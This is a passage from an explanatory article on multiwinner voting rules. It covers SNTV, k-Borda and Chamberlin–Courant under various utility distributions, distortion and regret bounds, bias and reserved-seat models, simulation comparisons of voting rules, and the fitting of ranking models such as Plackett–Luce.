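The distribution can change the best committee under this aim too. If voters are equally likely to love or hate each candidate, the scores are 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The committee of A and C then beats the committee of A and B by 82.9 to 82.1, because a second choice is nearly as good as a first and a third choice is usually one the voter hates.

The distribution also affects how much the choice of aim matters. Let w be the weight of a voter's less preferred member, so that w = 0 is the best-member aim and w = 1 is the sum aim. A and C become the best pair when w exceeds 0.15 with uniform utilities, or 0.79 with exponential utilities. With this Pareto distribution, A and B are the best pair for every w from 0 to 1.

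### Heavy tails make both rules approach SNTV

As α falls towards 1, the best scores approach those of plurality: 1 for first place and 0 for every other place.

Under the sum aim, each candidate's total approaches their number of first places, so the k candidates with the most first places win. Under the best-member aim, a committee's total approaches the number of ballots that rank a member first. Each ballot has only one first place, so this number is the sum of the members' first places, and the same k candidates win. Both rules therefore approach SNTV, which elects A and B in the example above.

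How close α must be to 1 for the best committee to match SNTV's depends on the ballots. With four candidates and α = 1.1, a second place is worth about 6% of a first, so 18 second places outweigh one first place. The best committee can therefore differ from SNTV's even when the tail is extremely heavy, if the electorate is large and the race for the last seat is close. If two candidates tie on first places, lower places break the tie for any α above 1.

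### Finding the best committee

The best committee under the sum aim is easy to find by adding up each candidate's scores and taking the top k. Under the best-member aim, a candidate's value depends on who else is on the committee, so the search may have to compare whole committees. With 50 candidates and ten seats, there are about 10 billion of them. Finding the Chamberlin–Courant winner is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every election unless P = NP.

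A greedy method fills the seats one at a time, adding the candidate who raises the total most. It can miss the best committee even in a tiny election. In the two-seat example with uniform utilities, it starts with C, who has the highest individual score, and then adds A. The committee of A and C scores 80 points, less than the 83.3 for A and B.

The loss is limited because adding a member never raises a large committee's score by more than it would raise the score of a smaller committee contained in it. Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023) note in *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* that committee scores generally have this property, called submodularity, while under SNTV and k-Borda a committee's score is the sum of its members' scores. Adding the entire best committee would close the gap between the current score and the best possible one, so at least one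 of its k members would close at least 1/k of the gap if added alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

*Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) describes this guarantee for Chamberlin–Courant, which is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best total. With Borda scores, *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* (2021) proves that the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the best total, where k is the number of seats. This guarantee is higher than 63% for five or more seats and reaches 82% with ten.

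### Committees and the worst utilities

If the distribution is unknown, we can again look for the worst utilities that fit the ballots. Caragiannis and colleagues do this for the best-member aim, assuming that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Besides distortion, they measure regret, which is the largest possible difference between the best committee's welfare and the elected committee's, divided by the number of voters.

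To find the worst case, compare the elected committee with a rival committee and give voters the following utilities:

- Voters whose first choice is on the elected committee value all m candidates equally, at 1/m.
- Voters who prefer the rival committee, because it contains someone they rank higher than any elected member, value everyone down to that candidate equally. If the candidate is in place j, each of these j candidates is worth 1/j, and the elected committee is worth 0.
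- All other voters value only their first choice, who is on neither committee.

Only the second group loses anything, and each of its members loses 1/j. Regret is the total of these losses for the worst rival, divided by the number of voters. Distortion is then

1 + m × regret / (share of first places held by the elected committee).

In the two-seat example, A and B are the safest pair by both regret and distortion. If they win, the 25 voters who rank D first can each lose a full point, so the regret is 0.25 and the distortion is 1 + 4 × 0.25/0.75, or about 2.3. If A and C win instead, the 35 voters who rank B first can also lose a full point each, which raises the regret to 0.60 and the distortion to 7.

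SNTV's regret is never more than one half. Let p be the share of first places held by its committee, and q the share held by rivals who are not on it. A voter who ranks one of these rivals first can lose 1, a voter who ranks an elected member first loses nothing, and anyone else can lose at most 1/2. The average loss is therefore at most

q + (1 − p − q)/2 = (1 + q − p)/2.

SNTV elects the candidates with the most first places, so q can't exceed p, and the average loss can't exceed 1/2. No deterministic rule can guarantee an average loss below 1/2 when the committee seats at most half of the candidates.

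SNTV has a distortion of at most 1 + m(m − k)/k. Caragiannis and his co-authors prove that no deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a factor of 8. The guarantee is weak, since the bound is about 24.3 with ten candidates and three seats.

Lotteries have much lower distortion in the worst case. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* (Borodin, Halpern and colleagues, 2022) closed the gap between the 2017 paper's upper and lower bounds, showing that the lowest possible distortion grows in proportion to m/k or √m, whichever is smaller. Extra seats don't reduce the order of distortion until the committee has about √m seats, because they also improve the best possible committee, with which the elected one is compared.

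For k up to √m, the method tosses a coin. On heads, it picks k candidates at random, which gives an expected welfare of at least n/m with n voters. On tails, it draws a larger committee of about k√m candidates from a "stable lottery" and picks k of them at random. A stable lottery guarantees that, on average, at most n/√m voters prefer any given committee of size k to the larger one. The larger committee's expected welfare is therefore at most n/√m below that of the best committee of size k. Each of its members is picked in the final draw with probability 1/√m, so the final committee keeps at least that share of its welfare on average. Together, the two halves give a distortion of at most about 2√m.

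Borodin and his co-authors show that distortion stays at the same order when voters rank only their top √m candidates. For rules without a lottery, first choices are enough, because SNTV uses only those and achieves the best possible order.

These results assume honest ballots. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Bhaskar and colleagues studied lottery rules for multi-winner elections under which no voter can gain by lying. Such rules can achieve distortion within a logarithmic factor of the best ranking-based rules that assume honesty.

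### What happened with simulated and real preferences

Caragiannis and his colleagues also tested the rule that minimises regret, the rule that minimises distortion and nine established rules. Each election had 8 voters, 10 candidates and one to four seats, and they ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. Some simulations used random utilities, some used real ratings of jokes, and others used real rankings, including rankings of sushi and T-shirt designs, with random utilities consistent with those rankings.

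Borda did well for one seat but not for larger committees. Plurality (called SNTV when there are several seats) and the single transferable vote showed the opposite pattern. This fits the best-member aim, because a candidate like C can have a high Borda score by being everyone's second choice but adds nothing for voters whose favourite is already on the committee.

The rule that minimises worst-case regret beat the rule that minimises worst-case distortion, even on average distortion. It also beat all nine established rules in every case except one-seat elections with the joke ratings. Average losses were far below the worst-case bounds, and regret was generally under 0.1.

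However, the experiments didn't include Chamberlin–Courant with exponential scores, which has the highest expected welfare, and so the lowest average regret, both for the random utilities and for the real rankings with random utilities. This is because the random utilities were drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative utilities that add up to 1, and drawing exponential utilities and dividing them by their total produces the same distribution. The regret rule's success still shows that it works well without a known distribution.

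The regret rule is NP-hard to compute too. The researchers wrote it as an integer program and could solve elections with 15 voters, 50 candidates and three seats in under ten seconds. They chose the regret rule over the distortion rule for RoboVote, a non-profit website for group decisions, because it had done better in the experiments.

### Other information and other measures of loss

Asking voters roughly how much they value each candidate can reduce the worst-case loss. Latifian and colleagues divide the range of utilities into bands with t thresholds. Voters report which band each candidate falls into, and the rule treats each utility as the lowest value in its band. It then elects the committee with the highest total of these values.

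If neighbouring thresholds differ by a factor of δ, this underestimates any utility above the lowest threshold by at most that factor. Setting the lowest threshold at 1/(2m) ensures that the utilities below it make up at most half of the best committee's welfare. Distortion is therefore at most 2δ, or 2(2m)^(1/t). With ten candidates and four thresholds, this bound is 4.2 for any number of seats. It holds for the sum aim, the best-member aim and the intermediate aims in their framework, although the elected committee may differ from one aim to another.

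The choice of aim matters more when researchers judge a committee by its distance from voters, as in a spatial model. If they add up each voter's distances to all members, committees can do as well in the worst case as single winners. *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (2024) credits this result to Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy, who repeatedly apply the best single-winner rule. *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (2024) reports that if only each voter's nearest member counts, the loss can be unlimited under any deterministic rule.

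Suppose four candidates, A, B, C and D, compete for three seats. A's and B's supporters rank each other's candidate second, and so do C's and D's supporters. Any committee leaves out one candidate, say A. The ballots are consistent with C and D being at the same point, A and B being some distance apart, and every voter being exactly where their favourite is. Electing A, B and C would then put every voter at zero distance from the nearest member, while leaving out A puts A's supporters at a positive distance, so the ratio is infinite. The same can happen whichever candidate is left out, because you can't tell from the ballots which pair is close together.

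### Proportional representation

Neither aim guarantees seats in proportion to votes. Suppose two parties, X and Y, each nominate five candidates for five seats. X has 75% of the voters and Y has 25%. Everyone ranks their own party's candidates above the other party's, and each party's supporters are evenly divided among all the possible orders of its candidates.

Such ballots would almost never come from i.i.d. utilities in a large electorate. But the best scores stay the same in Pivato's model, where the rankings are fixed and only the utilities are random. The best division of seats between X and Y is then:

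| Utilities | Sum aim | Best-member aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| Exponential | 5–0 | 4–1 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 5–0 | 5–0 |

An exactly proportional result would be 3.75 to 1.25, so 4–1 is the closest. Under the sum aim, every X candidate scores higher than every Y candidate, so X takes all the seats.

Under the best-member aim, exponential utilities give the same result as the D'Hondt method, a common way of allocating seats between parties. D'Hondt gives each seat in turn to the party with the most votes per seat, counting the new one. The results match because the exponential distribution is memoryless, so a voter's utilities for their own party's five candidates exceed their utility for their sixth choice by five independent exponential amounts. With mean 1, the largest of j such amounts averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, so a party's j-th seat adds 1/j for each of its supporters.

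With uniform utilities, the benefit of each extra seat falls faster. A party's first seat moves the average rank of its supporters' favorite committee member from 6 to 3, its second seat from 3 to 2, and its fourth only from 1.5 to 1.2. Y's second seat therefore adds more welfare than X's fourth, although Y has a third as many voters. With Pareto utilities, the benefit falls so slowly that X's fifth seat adds more than Y's first.

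Someone who wants a quarter of the voters to get about a quarter of the seats, whatever the distribution of utilities, must therefore require this separately from welfare. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* also treats welfare and proportional fairness as different standards for a voting rule.

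## What do studies of biased and simulated committee elections show?

People who choose a committee or a shortlist may systematically undervalue some of the candidates. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when reserving a place for such candidates raises the true quality of those chosen. Their answer depends on the tail of the quality distribution.

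### Reserving a place for an undervalued group

Suppose n applicants belong to group Y and rn to group X, where r is at most 1. Every applicant's true value is drawn independently from the same Pareto distribution, with minimum 1 and tail index α above 1. A hiring committee sees the Y applicants' values correctly but divides the X applicants' values by d. It interviews the k applicants who look best, and its utility is the sum of their true values.

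The reserved place follows the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 and which required teams looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. In the model, if all k finalists come from Y, the committee must replace the lowest-ranked finalist with the best X applicant. This can make the group of finalists better or worse. The committee ranked the replaced finalist higher, but it was comparing that finalist's true value with a marked-down value for the X applicant.

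Dividing a Pareto value by d makes it d^α times less likely to exceed any high threshold. Among the top applicants, the mark-down therefore affects the committee's ranking as if group X had shrunk from rn members to cn, where c = r/d^α. With two finalists and many applicants, the reserved place raises the expected payoff exactly when

r^(1/α) × [1 − (c/(1 + c))^s × (1 + s/(1 + c))] × (1 + c)^(1+s) / s > 1, where s = 1 − 1/α.

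The left side is the average value of the applicant brought in, divided by the average value of the one displaced, when the rule changes the result. For example, with equal groups and α = 2, if the committee divides X's values by 3, both finalists come from Y 81% of the time, and the applicant brought in is worth 27% more on average than the one displaced. If it divides them by only 1.2, both finalists come from Y 35% of the time, and the applicant brought in is worth 25% less on average.

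The formula gives these thresholds:

| Tail index α | Mark-down d above which the rule helps, equal groups | Smallest r at which the rule can ever help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.49 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.85 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 2.32 | 19% |
| 1.1 | 3.36 | 7% |

A heavier tail has two opposite effects. It spreads out applicants' values, so a given mark-down hides fewer of the best X applicants and the bias must be larger before the rule helps. But it also raises the average value of a group's best applicant relative to its second best, so even a small group's best applicant can be worth more on average than Y's second best. The small group's best applicant is still usually the weaker of the two, but rare exceptional ones raise the average. This explains why Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the rule sometimes helps only at intermediate values of α. If X is 30% as large as Y and the committee divides X's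 values by 10, the rule helps when α is 2 or 2.5. It hurts when α is 1.2, because the mark-down is too small, and when α is 4, because the group is too small.

They also prove that adding finalists never turns a helpful rule into a harmful one. The results are for large numbers of applicants, but the errors are already small with about 50.

The tail also affects estimates of bias from past decisions, because the same hiring record could come from a mild bias with a light tail or a strong bias with a heavy one. Suppose the groups are equally large, the employer hires one person a year, and one hire in five comes from X. The best estimate of d is then 4^(1/α), which is 1.6 if α is 3 (a lighter tail) and 2.5 if α is 1.5 (a heavier tail).

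These results assume that the two groups' true values follow the same distribution. If X's true values were lower, a committee that ranked X's candidates lower might be right, and the reserved place could reduce quality even when the formula predicts an improvement.

### From one evaluator to many ballots

Boehmer and colleagues extend the model to elections. Each candidate has an intrinsic utility ω. A voter's true utility for a candidate is ω times a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each voter and candidate. Biased voters divide their utilities for candidates from a disadvantaged group by d and rank all candidates by the resulting utilities.

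The aim is to find the committee that would score highest if voters had cast unbiased ballots. Success is therefore measured by this score, under a chosen rule such as SNTV or k-Borda, rather than by welfare. The remedy is to require at least ℓ members from the disadvantaged group.

This can work because the bias shrinks the utilities of all disadvantaged candidates by the same factor. Within each group, candidates with a higher ω still tend to rank higher, so in a large enough electorate the best candidates in each group have the highest scores in that group. The bias distorts only comparisons between the groups. SNTV and k-Borda therefore give the unbiased result if ℓ seats go to the top-scoring disadvantaged candidates and the rest go to the top scorers in the other group, where ℓ is the number of disadvantaged candidates who would have won without bias.

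Nobody can observe the right ℓ directly. If the two groups are equally strong, the right value is close to the disadvantaged group's share of the candidates multiplied by the number of seats. Otherwise, the organisers need other evidence of how many seats the group deserves.

### How many voters each rule needs

How large the electorate must be depends on a property that Boehmer and colleagues call smoothness. It consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, written here as a, b and g:

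- Take any candidate who deserves a seat, and add them to a committee of all the other candidates. On average, each ballot's score then rises by at least a times the points for a first place, with or without bias.
- If one candidate truly contributes at most b times as much as another from the same group, then on the biased ballots they contribute at most g times as much.

With m candidates and k seats, a greedy method that fills the reserved seats first achieves at least a share b − ε of the best possible score, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of voters is at least

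16k × log(m/δ) / (a × min(ε, 1 − g))².

Halving *a* therefore quadruples this number. Under SNTV, *a* can't exceed a deserving candidate's chance of coming first on a ballot, and bias can make that chance tiny. Under k-Borda, *a* depends on the candidate's average score, which bias reduces much less.

Suppose an election has 20 candidates, ten advantaged and ten disadvantaged. The advantaged candidates and one disadvantaged candidate, Dana, have ω = 1. The other nine have ω = 0.8. Voters halve their utilities for disadvantaged candidates, and one seat is reserved for that group.

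| | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's first places | 8.7% | 1 in 11,700 |
| First places of each of the other nine | 0.4% | 1 in 238,000 |
| Dana's average Borda score | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Average Borda score of each of the other nine | 8.4 | 6.4 |

A biased voter's utility for Dana is at most 1/2, so Dana comes first only if all ten advantaged candidates fall below 1/2. Under SNTV, it takes about 35,000 voters to give Dana a 95% chance of getting even one first place. In a much smaller electorate, all ten disadvantaged candidates will usually have no first places, and a tie-break will decide who gets the reserved seat. Under k-Borda, about 120 voters give Dana a 95% chance of scoring highest among the disadvantaged candidates.

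Each extra advantaged candidate at least halves Dana's chance of coming first, so the number of voters needed can grow exponentially with the number of candidates under SNTV, while it grows only polynomially under k-Borda.

The paper makes the same claim about Chamberlin–Courant as about SNTV, but its proof that so many voters are necessary doesn't cover Chamberlin–Courant. The proof uses the score a candidate earns as the only member of a committee. Under Chamberlin–Courant, this is the candidate's Borda score, which doesn't become tiny. In the example, the greedy method would fill the reserved seat first and choose the same candidate as k-Borda.

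### What changes when the tail is heavier

The bounds for particular rules assume that the random draws multiplying ω have a tail no heavier than an exponential distribution's. The general theorem about smoothness and the theorem that too few voters make the reserved seats useless don't need this assumption. But without it, *a* has to be worked out again for each distribution.

For SNTV, the simplest case is one disadvantaged candidate against a number of equally good advantaged ones. If voters halve their utilities for the disadvantaged candidate, that candidate's chance of coming first is:

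| Utilities | 10 rivals | 20 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 11,264 | 1 in 22 million |
| Exponential | 1 in 66 | 1 in 231 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 84 |
| Any of these, without bias | 1 in 11 | 1 in 21 |

Only the uniform row shows exponential decline. Uniform utilities have a maximum, so a candidate whose maximum is halved can come first only if every rival's utility is below half the usual maximum. Under the Pareto distribution, the mark-down divides the chance of coming first by d^α regardless of the number of rivals, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

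Boehmer and colleagues say their bounds cover the exponential distribution. But the bounds apply only if the mark-down is severe enough, and for exponential utilities the required severity increases with the number of advantaged candidates. At any fixed mark-down, a marked-down candidate's chance of coming first falls only polynomially as that number grows.

The case for k-Borda over SNTV is therefore strongest when utilities are uniformly distributed, since k-Borda is then also the best rule under the sum aim. With heavier tails, SNTV is less vulnerable to this kind of bias and the best scores are closer to SNTV's, so both arguments for k-Borda are weaker.

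### A simulation of biased ballots

Boehmer and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 candidates, ten seats and 25, 50 or 100 voters. They drew rankings directly from four standard models, including impartial culture and the Mallows model, without using utilities. They split the candidates at random into two equal groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. To add bias, they repeatedly swapped a disadvantaged candidate with an advantaged one ranked lower, usually choosing pairs close together on the ballot.

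With the right number of seats reserved, k-Borda recovered more than 99% of the best possible score in every setting. SNTV recovered as little as 75%, though it did better with more voters.

These percentages exaggerate the difference because they don't subtract what a random committee would score. Under impartial culture with 100 voters, a random committee gets about 92% of the best k-Borda score, but only about half of the best SNTV score. The simulations also don't test the exponential result, which comes from dividing utilities. For bias by swaps, the paper's theory gives bounds of the same form for both rules.

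### Comparing rules by the principles they break

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, compared 14 committee rules on a much larger set of simulated elections. Each election had 50 voters and five to seven candidates, and they tested every possible number of seats. They generated ballots in 16 ways and simulated 25,000 elections for each combination of settings. The ballot models ranged from impartial culture to every voter casting the same ballot. Others placed voters and candidates at random points in space, made voters likely to copy earlier ballots, or had everyone rank one half of the candidates above the other half.

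The study measured how often each rule's committee broke 13 principles. One is that a candidate ranked first by a majority must win a seat. Another is that a rule must elect a Condorcet committee if there is one, meaning a committee whose members would each beat every non-member in a two-way vote. Several others protect large minorities. The researchers also tested the rules on real elections from the PrefLib database, of which 15 had five candidates, 19 had six and 22 had seven.

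This table gives the average percentage of principles broken:

| | Simulated, 5 candidates | 6 | 7 | Real, 5 candidates | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Bloc | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Single transferable vote | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| SNTV | 7.8 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, approval version | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
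| Neural network | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Random committee | 21.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 30.3 |

Bloc gives a point to each of a voter's top k candidates. The approval version of Chamberlin–Courant counts the voters who have at least one of their top k candidates on the committee.

k-Borda came first or second among the 14 established rules in all six columns. Other rules moved around more. The single transferable vote was fifth or sixth in the simulations but first or second in the real elections. SNTV was always ninth in the simulations, but seventh, third and eighth in the real elections.

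SNTV did poorly in the simulations partly because in one model everyone votes identically. A single candidate then gets all the first places, and an alphabetical tie-break fills the other seats. Ties also worsened Chamberlin–Courant's results. With seven candidates, it violated 19.5% of the principles, compared with 6.1% for a version that breaks ties in favour of committees where more voters have a second candidate they approve of.

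The neural network is the clearest example of how much the ballot model matters. Caiata and colleagues trained it to break as few principles as possible, and it beat every established rule in the simulations. But on real elections, a network trained on a mixture of all 16 models did worse than k-Borda, Bloc, the single transferable vote and SNTV. The real samples are small, so modest differences between rules could be due to chance. This reversal, however, is large and appears for all three numbers of candidates.

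The averages also depend on which principles the study included. Some of the 13 imply others, so a rule that breaks one may be penalised several times for the same fault.

### Broken principles and welfare

These simulations show how rules treat different kinds of ballots, but they can't show which committee is best for voters, because that depends on utilities.

In the earlier two-seat election, 40 voters ranked the candidates A, C, B, D, 35 ranked them B, C, A, D, and 25 ranked them D, C, A, B. A and C form a Condorcet committee, since each would beat both B and D in a two-way vote. SNTV violates the Condorcet principle by electing A and B. With uniform utilities and the sum aim, A and C are the better pair. But with Pareto utilities and α = 2, A and B have the higher expected welfare, so SNTV's choice would count as a failure under the study's measure even though it is the better committee.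 SNTV violated this principle in 62% of the simulated elections with seven candidates, compared with 12.5% for k-Borda. Without utilities, we can't tell how many of those choices lowered welfare.

Caiata and colleagues also searched by computer for positional scores that broke fewer principles than Borda's. With seven candidates and three seats, they found scores of 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0, which reduced the rate of violations from 2.2% to 1.8%. These scores drop most sharply after third place, and the search generally produced scores that fell sharply after as many places as there were seats. The best scores for welfare under the sum aim have no such drop, because they depend only on the distribution of utilities and not on the number of seats.

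### How often the rules elect the same committee

The same study measured how much the rules' committees differ, on a scale from 0 for identical committees to 1 for committees that share as few members as possible. With seven candidates, SNTV and k-Borda differed by 0.46 in the simulations and 0.42 in the real elections. A randomly chosen committee would differ from any other by 0.71 on average. Bloc and k-Borda differed less, by 0.25 in the simulations and 0.15 in the real elections.

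A stricter test is how often two rules elect exactly the same committee. The figures below are new calculations of this for SNTV (also called k-plurality), k-Borda and k-antiplurality, which elects the k candidates ranked last by the fewest voters. They assume impartial culture and a large electorate.

| | 3 candidates, 1 or 2 seats | 4 candidates, 2 seats |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV and k-Borda | 76% | 55% |
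| k-Borda and k-antiplurality | 76% | 55% |
| SNTV and k-antiplurality | 53% | 28% |
| Two random committees | 33% | 17% |

With three candidates, SNTV, k-antiplurality and k-Borda all elect the same committee 53% of the time. In this case, a candidate's Borda score is the sum of their plurality and antiplurality scores, so whenever SNTV and k-antiplurality elect the same committee, k-Borda elects it too.

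The rules agree less as candidates are added because they use increasingly different parts of the ballot. In a large electorate under impartial culture, the correlation between a candidate's totals under two rules equals the correlation between the points those rules give to each place. For SNTV and k-antiplurality with m candidates, this correlation is 1/(m − 1), or 0.5 with three candidates and 0.11 with ten. For SNTV and k-Borda, it is √(3/(m + 1)), which falls more slowly, from 0.87 with three candidates to 0.52 with ten.

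These rates are the same for i.i.d. uniform, exponential and Pareto utilities, because all of them produce impartial culture. They don't apply when candidates differ in strength. If candidates differ only in strength and the noise is unbounded, the three rules elect the same committee in a large enough electorate. If some candidates divide opinion, the rules may elect different committees however many voters there are.

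## Which distributions fit real voters?

Impartial culture is easy to test against real ballots, and with it the assumption of i.i.d. utilities. The shape of the utility distribution is much harder to test, because any increasing transformation of a voter's utilities leaves the ballot unchanged. Rankings alone therefore can't identify the scale of utilities or how heavy their tail is, however many people vote. Identifying these requires ratings, choices between lotteries or some other evidence of how strongly voters feel.

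### What votes and lotteries reveal

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) works out what we can infer about welfare from a vote when all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose everyone gets a utility of 0.6 from the current policy, and 55% vote for a new one. Those voters must value the new policy at between 0.6 and 1, and the other 45% must value it at between 0 and 0.6. The new policy's average utility is therefore between 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82.

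This range always includes the welfare of the current policy, so the vote can't show which policy is better. One response is to choose the policy with the smaller worst-case loss. Adopting the new policy could lower welfare by up to 0.27 per person, while keeping the current one could forgo a gain of up to 0.22, so this approach favors the current policy even though a majority voted against it. In general, it favors the new policy only if that policy's vote share exceeds the current policy's average utility. If utilities had no maximum, the range would have no upper limit.

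Choices between lotteries reveal more than rankings do. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that such choices identify the distribution of preferences uniquely if people maximise expected utility. The voter from the first example has utilities of 0.62 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.81 for C. If offered either A for certain or a lottery that elects C with probability p and otherwise B, this voter prefers the lottery once p exceeds (0.62 − 0.35)/(0.81 − 0.35), or about 59%. The other voter with the same ballot, whose utilities were 0.80, 0.01 and 0.81, prefers the lottery only when p exceeds about 99%.

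Voters' answers to questions about lotteries show where each voter's utility for their middle choice lies between their utilities for the other two. But multiplying all of a voter's utilities by a hundred changes none of the answers, so they can't show whether one voter cares more than another.

### Fitting the Plackett–Luce model

Researchers can use ballots to test a model of how voters rank candidates. They usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate strengths that make the observed ballots most probable.

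If each choice down the ballot counts as a win for the chosen candidate, the best-fitting Plackett–Luce weights make each candidate's expected number of wins equal the actual number, given who was available at each choice. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, similarly interpret several estimation methods as matching observed ranks to expected ones.

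In the original ten-voter election, A came first on five ballots and last on the other five. A therefore has 5 wins, while B has 7 and C has 8. If the weights a, b and c add up to 1, A's equation is

10a + 4a/(a + c) + a/(a + b) = 5,

because A was available for all ten first choices, four second choices against C and one against B. Solving this together with the equations for B and C gives weights of about 0.28 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.34 for C.

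The fit is poor. Under the fitted model, A should come first on 28% of ballots and second on 31%, but A came first on half of them and never second. If the model were right, there would be about a 2% chance that none of ten voters ranked A second. A thousand voters with the same pattern would leave no doubt that the model is wrong.

### Fitting other distributions

Because normal noise gives no simple formula for a ballot's probability, Azari Soufiani and colleagues use Monte Carlo expectation maximisation, which treats the utilities as missing data and fills them in by simulation. If every spread is fixed, the method works as follows:

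1. Guess each candidate's mean utility.
2. For every ballot, simulate utilities that agree with it. To do this, pick a place on the ballot at random and redraw that candidate's utility from its current normal distribution, allowing only values between the utilities of the candidates ranked just above and just below. Repeat this many times.
3. Average each candidate's simulated utilities over all the ballots. These averages are the new means.
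4. Go back to step 2 with the new means, and stop when they hardly change.

For example, suppose 75% of voters rank A above B, both means start at 0 and both standard deviations are 1. Voters who prefer A have an average simulated utility of 0.56 for A and −0.56 for B, and the others have the reverse. A's new mean is 0.75 × 0.56 − 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.28, and B's is −0.28. Further rounds widen the gap between the means from 0.56 to 0.95, where the model predicts that 75% of voters prefer A.

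The best fit exists only if the ballots contain enough disagreement. If every voter ranked A first, raising A's mean would always improve the fit, so the estimate of that mean would grow without limit. There is enough disagreement if, however we divide the candidates into two groups, at least one voter ranks someone in the first group above someone in the second.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues also prove that the method can't get stuck at a fit that is only locally best if the simulation is accurate and the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Gumbel densities are log-concave, but heavy-tailed densities aren't, because a log-concave density must fall at least exponentially in its tails. They name the Cauchy distribution as an example that their theorems cover, but it isn't log-concave.

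*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) has the same restriction. It lets the noise distribution be unknown but requires it to be log-concave with limited variance. It aims to recover the order of the options, not the shape of the noise.

Simulation is also slow. In 2012, the method took about 13 seconds per voter on an ordinary computer, or an hour for 280 voters. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) avoids the simulation by breaking each ballot into pairs. It then looks for the strengths that best explain how often each candidate beats each other candidate. This is easy for normal noise because the probability that one candidate beats another does have a simple formula. In tests on artificial data with normal utilities, this was faster and more accurate than an earlier method that also used pairs.

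The choice of which candidates to compare on each ballot can bias estimates of voters' preferences. Under the Plackett–Luce model with weights 3, 2 and 1 for candidates A, B and C, the odds that a voter prefers A to B are 3 to 2. If a researcher compares only the top two candidates on each ballot, the odds appear to be only 4 to 3, because A is first and B second on 33.3% of ballots, and B is first and A second on 25%. Zhao and Xia show that comparing each candidate with everyone ranked lower avoids this bias.

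Breaking ballots into pairs also loses the evidence that could tell Gumbel noise from its mirror image.

### Do normal utilities fit better?

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared normal utilities with the Plackett–Luce model on two sets of real rankings, the sushi data and ballots from an election. The election had 15 candidates and 280 voters, many of whom ranked only some of the candidates. The researchers fitted both models to 50 randomly chosen rankings and measured how well each predicted 100 rankings.

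| Data | Normal model's lead in log-likelihood | Average probability per ranking, relative to Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 40.1 | 1.5 times as high |
| Election | 87.4 | 2.4 times as high |

Both leads were statistically significant, but neither difference was significant when the models were fitted to only ten rankings. With 50 rankings, the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, also favoured the normal model, but not significantly.

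In both this comparison and the one by Mao and colleagues, the normal model had a separate spread for each candidate, while the Plackett–Luce model gave every candidate the same spread. The two studies are good evidence that some options divide opinion more than others, but they give little evidence on whether utilities have normal tails. A fairer test of the noise's shape would let Gumbel noise have a separate spread for each candidate too.

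Even the fitted spreads are only relative. Mao and colleagues had to set the mean utility of tuna sushi to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 before they could estimate the values for other types of sushi.

Allowing unequal noise can also make it harder to tell which candidate is strongest. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) explains that without restrictions on the noise, the same shares of first choices can come from different orders of strength. In an earlier example, a divisive candidate got 39% of first places despite having the lowest average utility. Someone who saw only the first places could fit a Plackett–Luce model in which this candidate was the strongest. The complete ballots are evidence against that model, because the same candidate is last on 47% of them.

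### Fitting groups of voters

Plackett–Luce does better if different groups of voters can have different weights. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, fitted such a model to a poll of 1,083 people taken a month before Ireland's five-candidate presidential election in 1997. The model also used voters' characteristics to predict which group they belonged to. The best version had four groups and used age and satisfaction with the government. One group favoured the conservative candidates, and the other three clearly favoured Mary McAleese (who won), Mary Banotti and Adi Roche respectively. Younger voters were much more likely to be in Roche's group.

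Gormley and Murphy checked whether Plackett–Luce described the choices within each group by fitting Benter's more general model, which raises all the weights to a power at each choice. A power below 1 makes that choice more random. The estimates for the second, third and fourth choices were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99, so Plackett–Luce, which sets every power to 1, was adequate. In data with more candidates, though, the estimated powers differed from 1, possibly because voters choose less carefully when they have a long list to rank.

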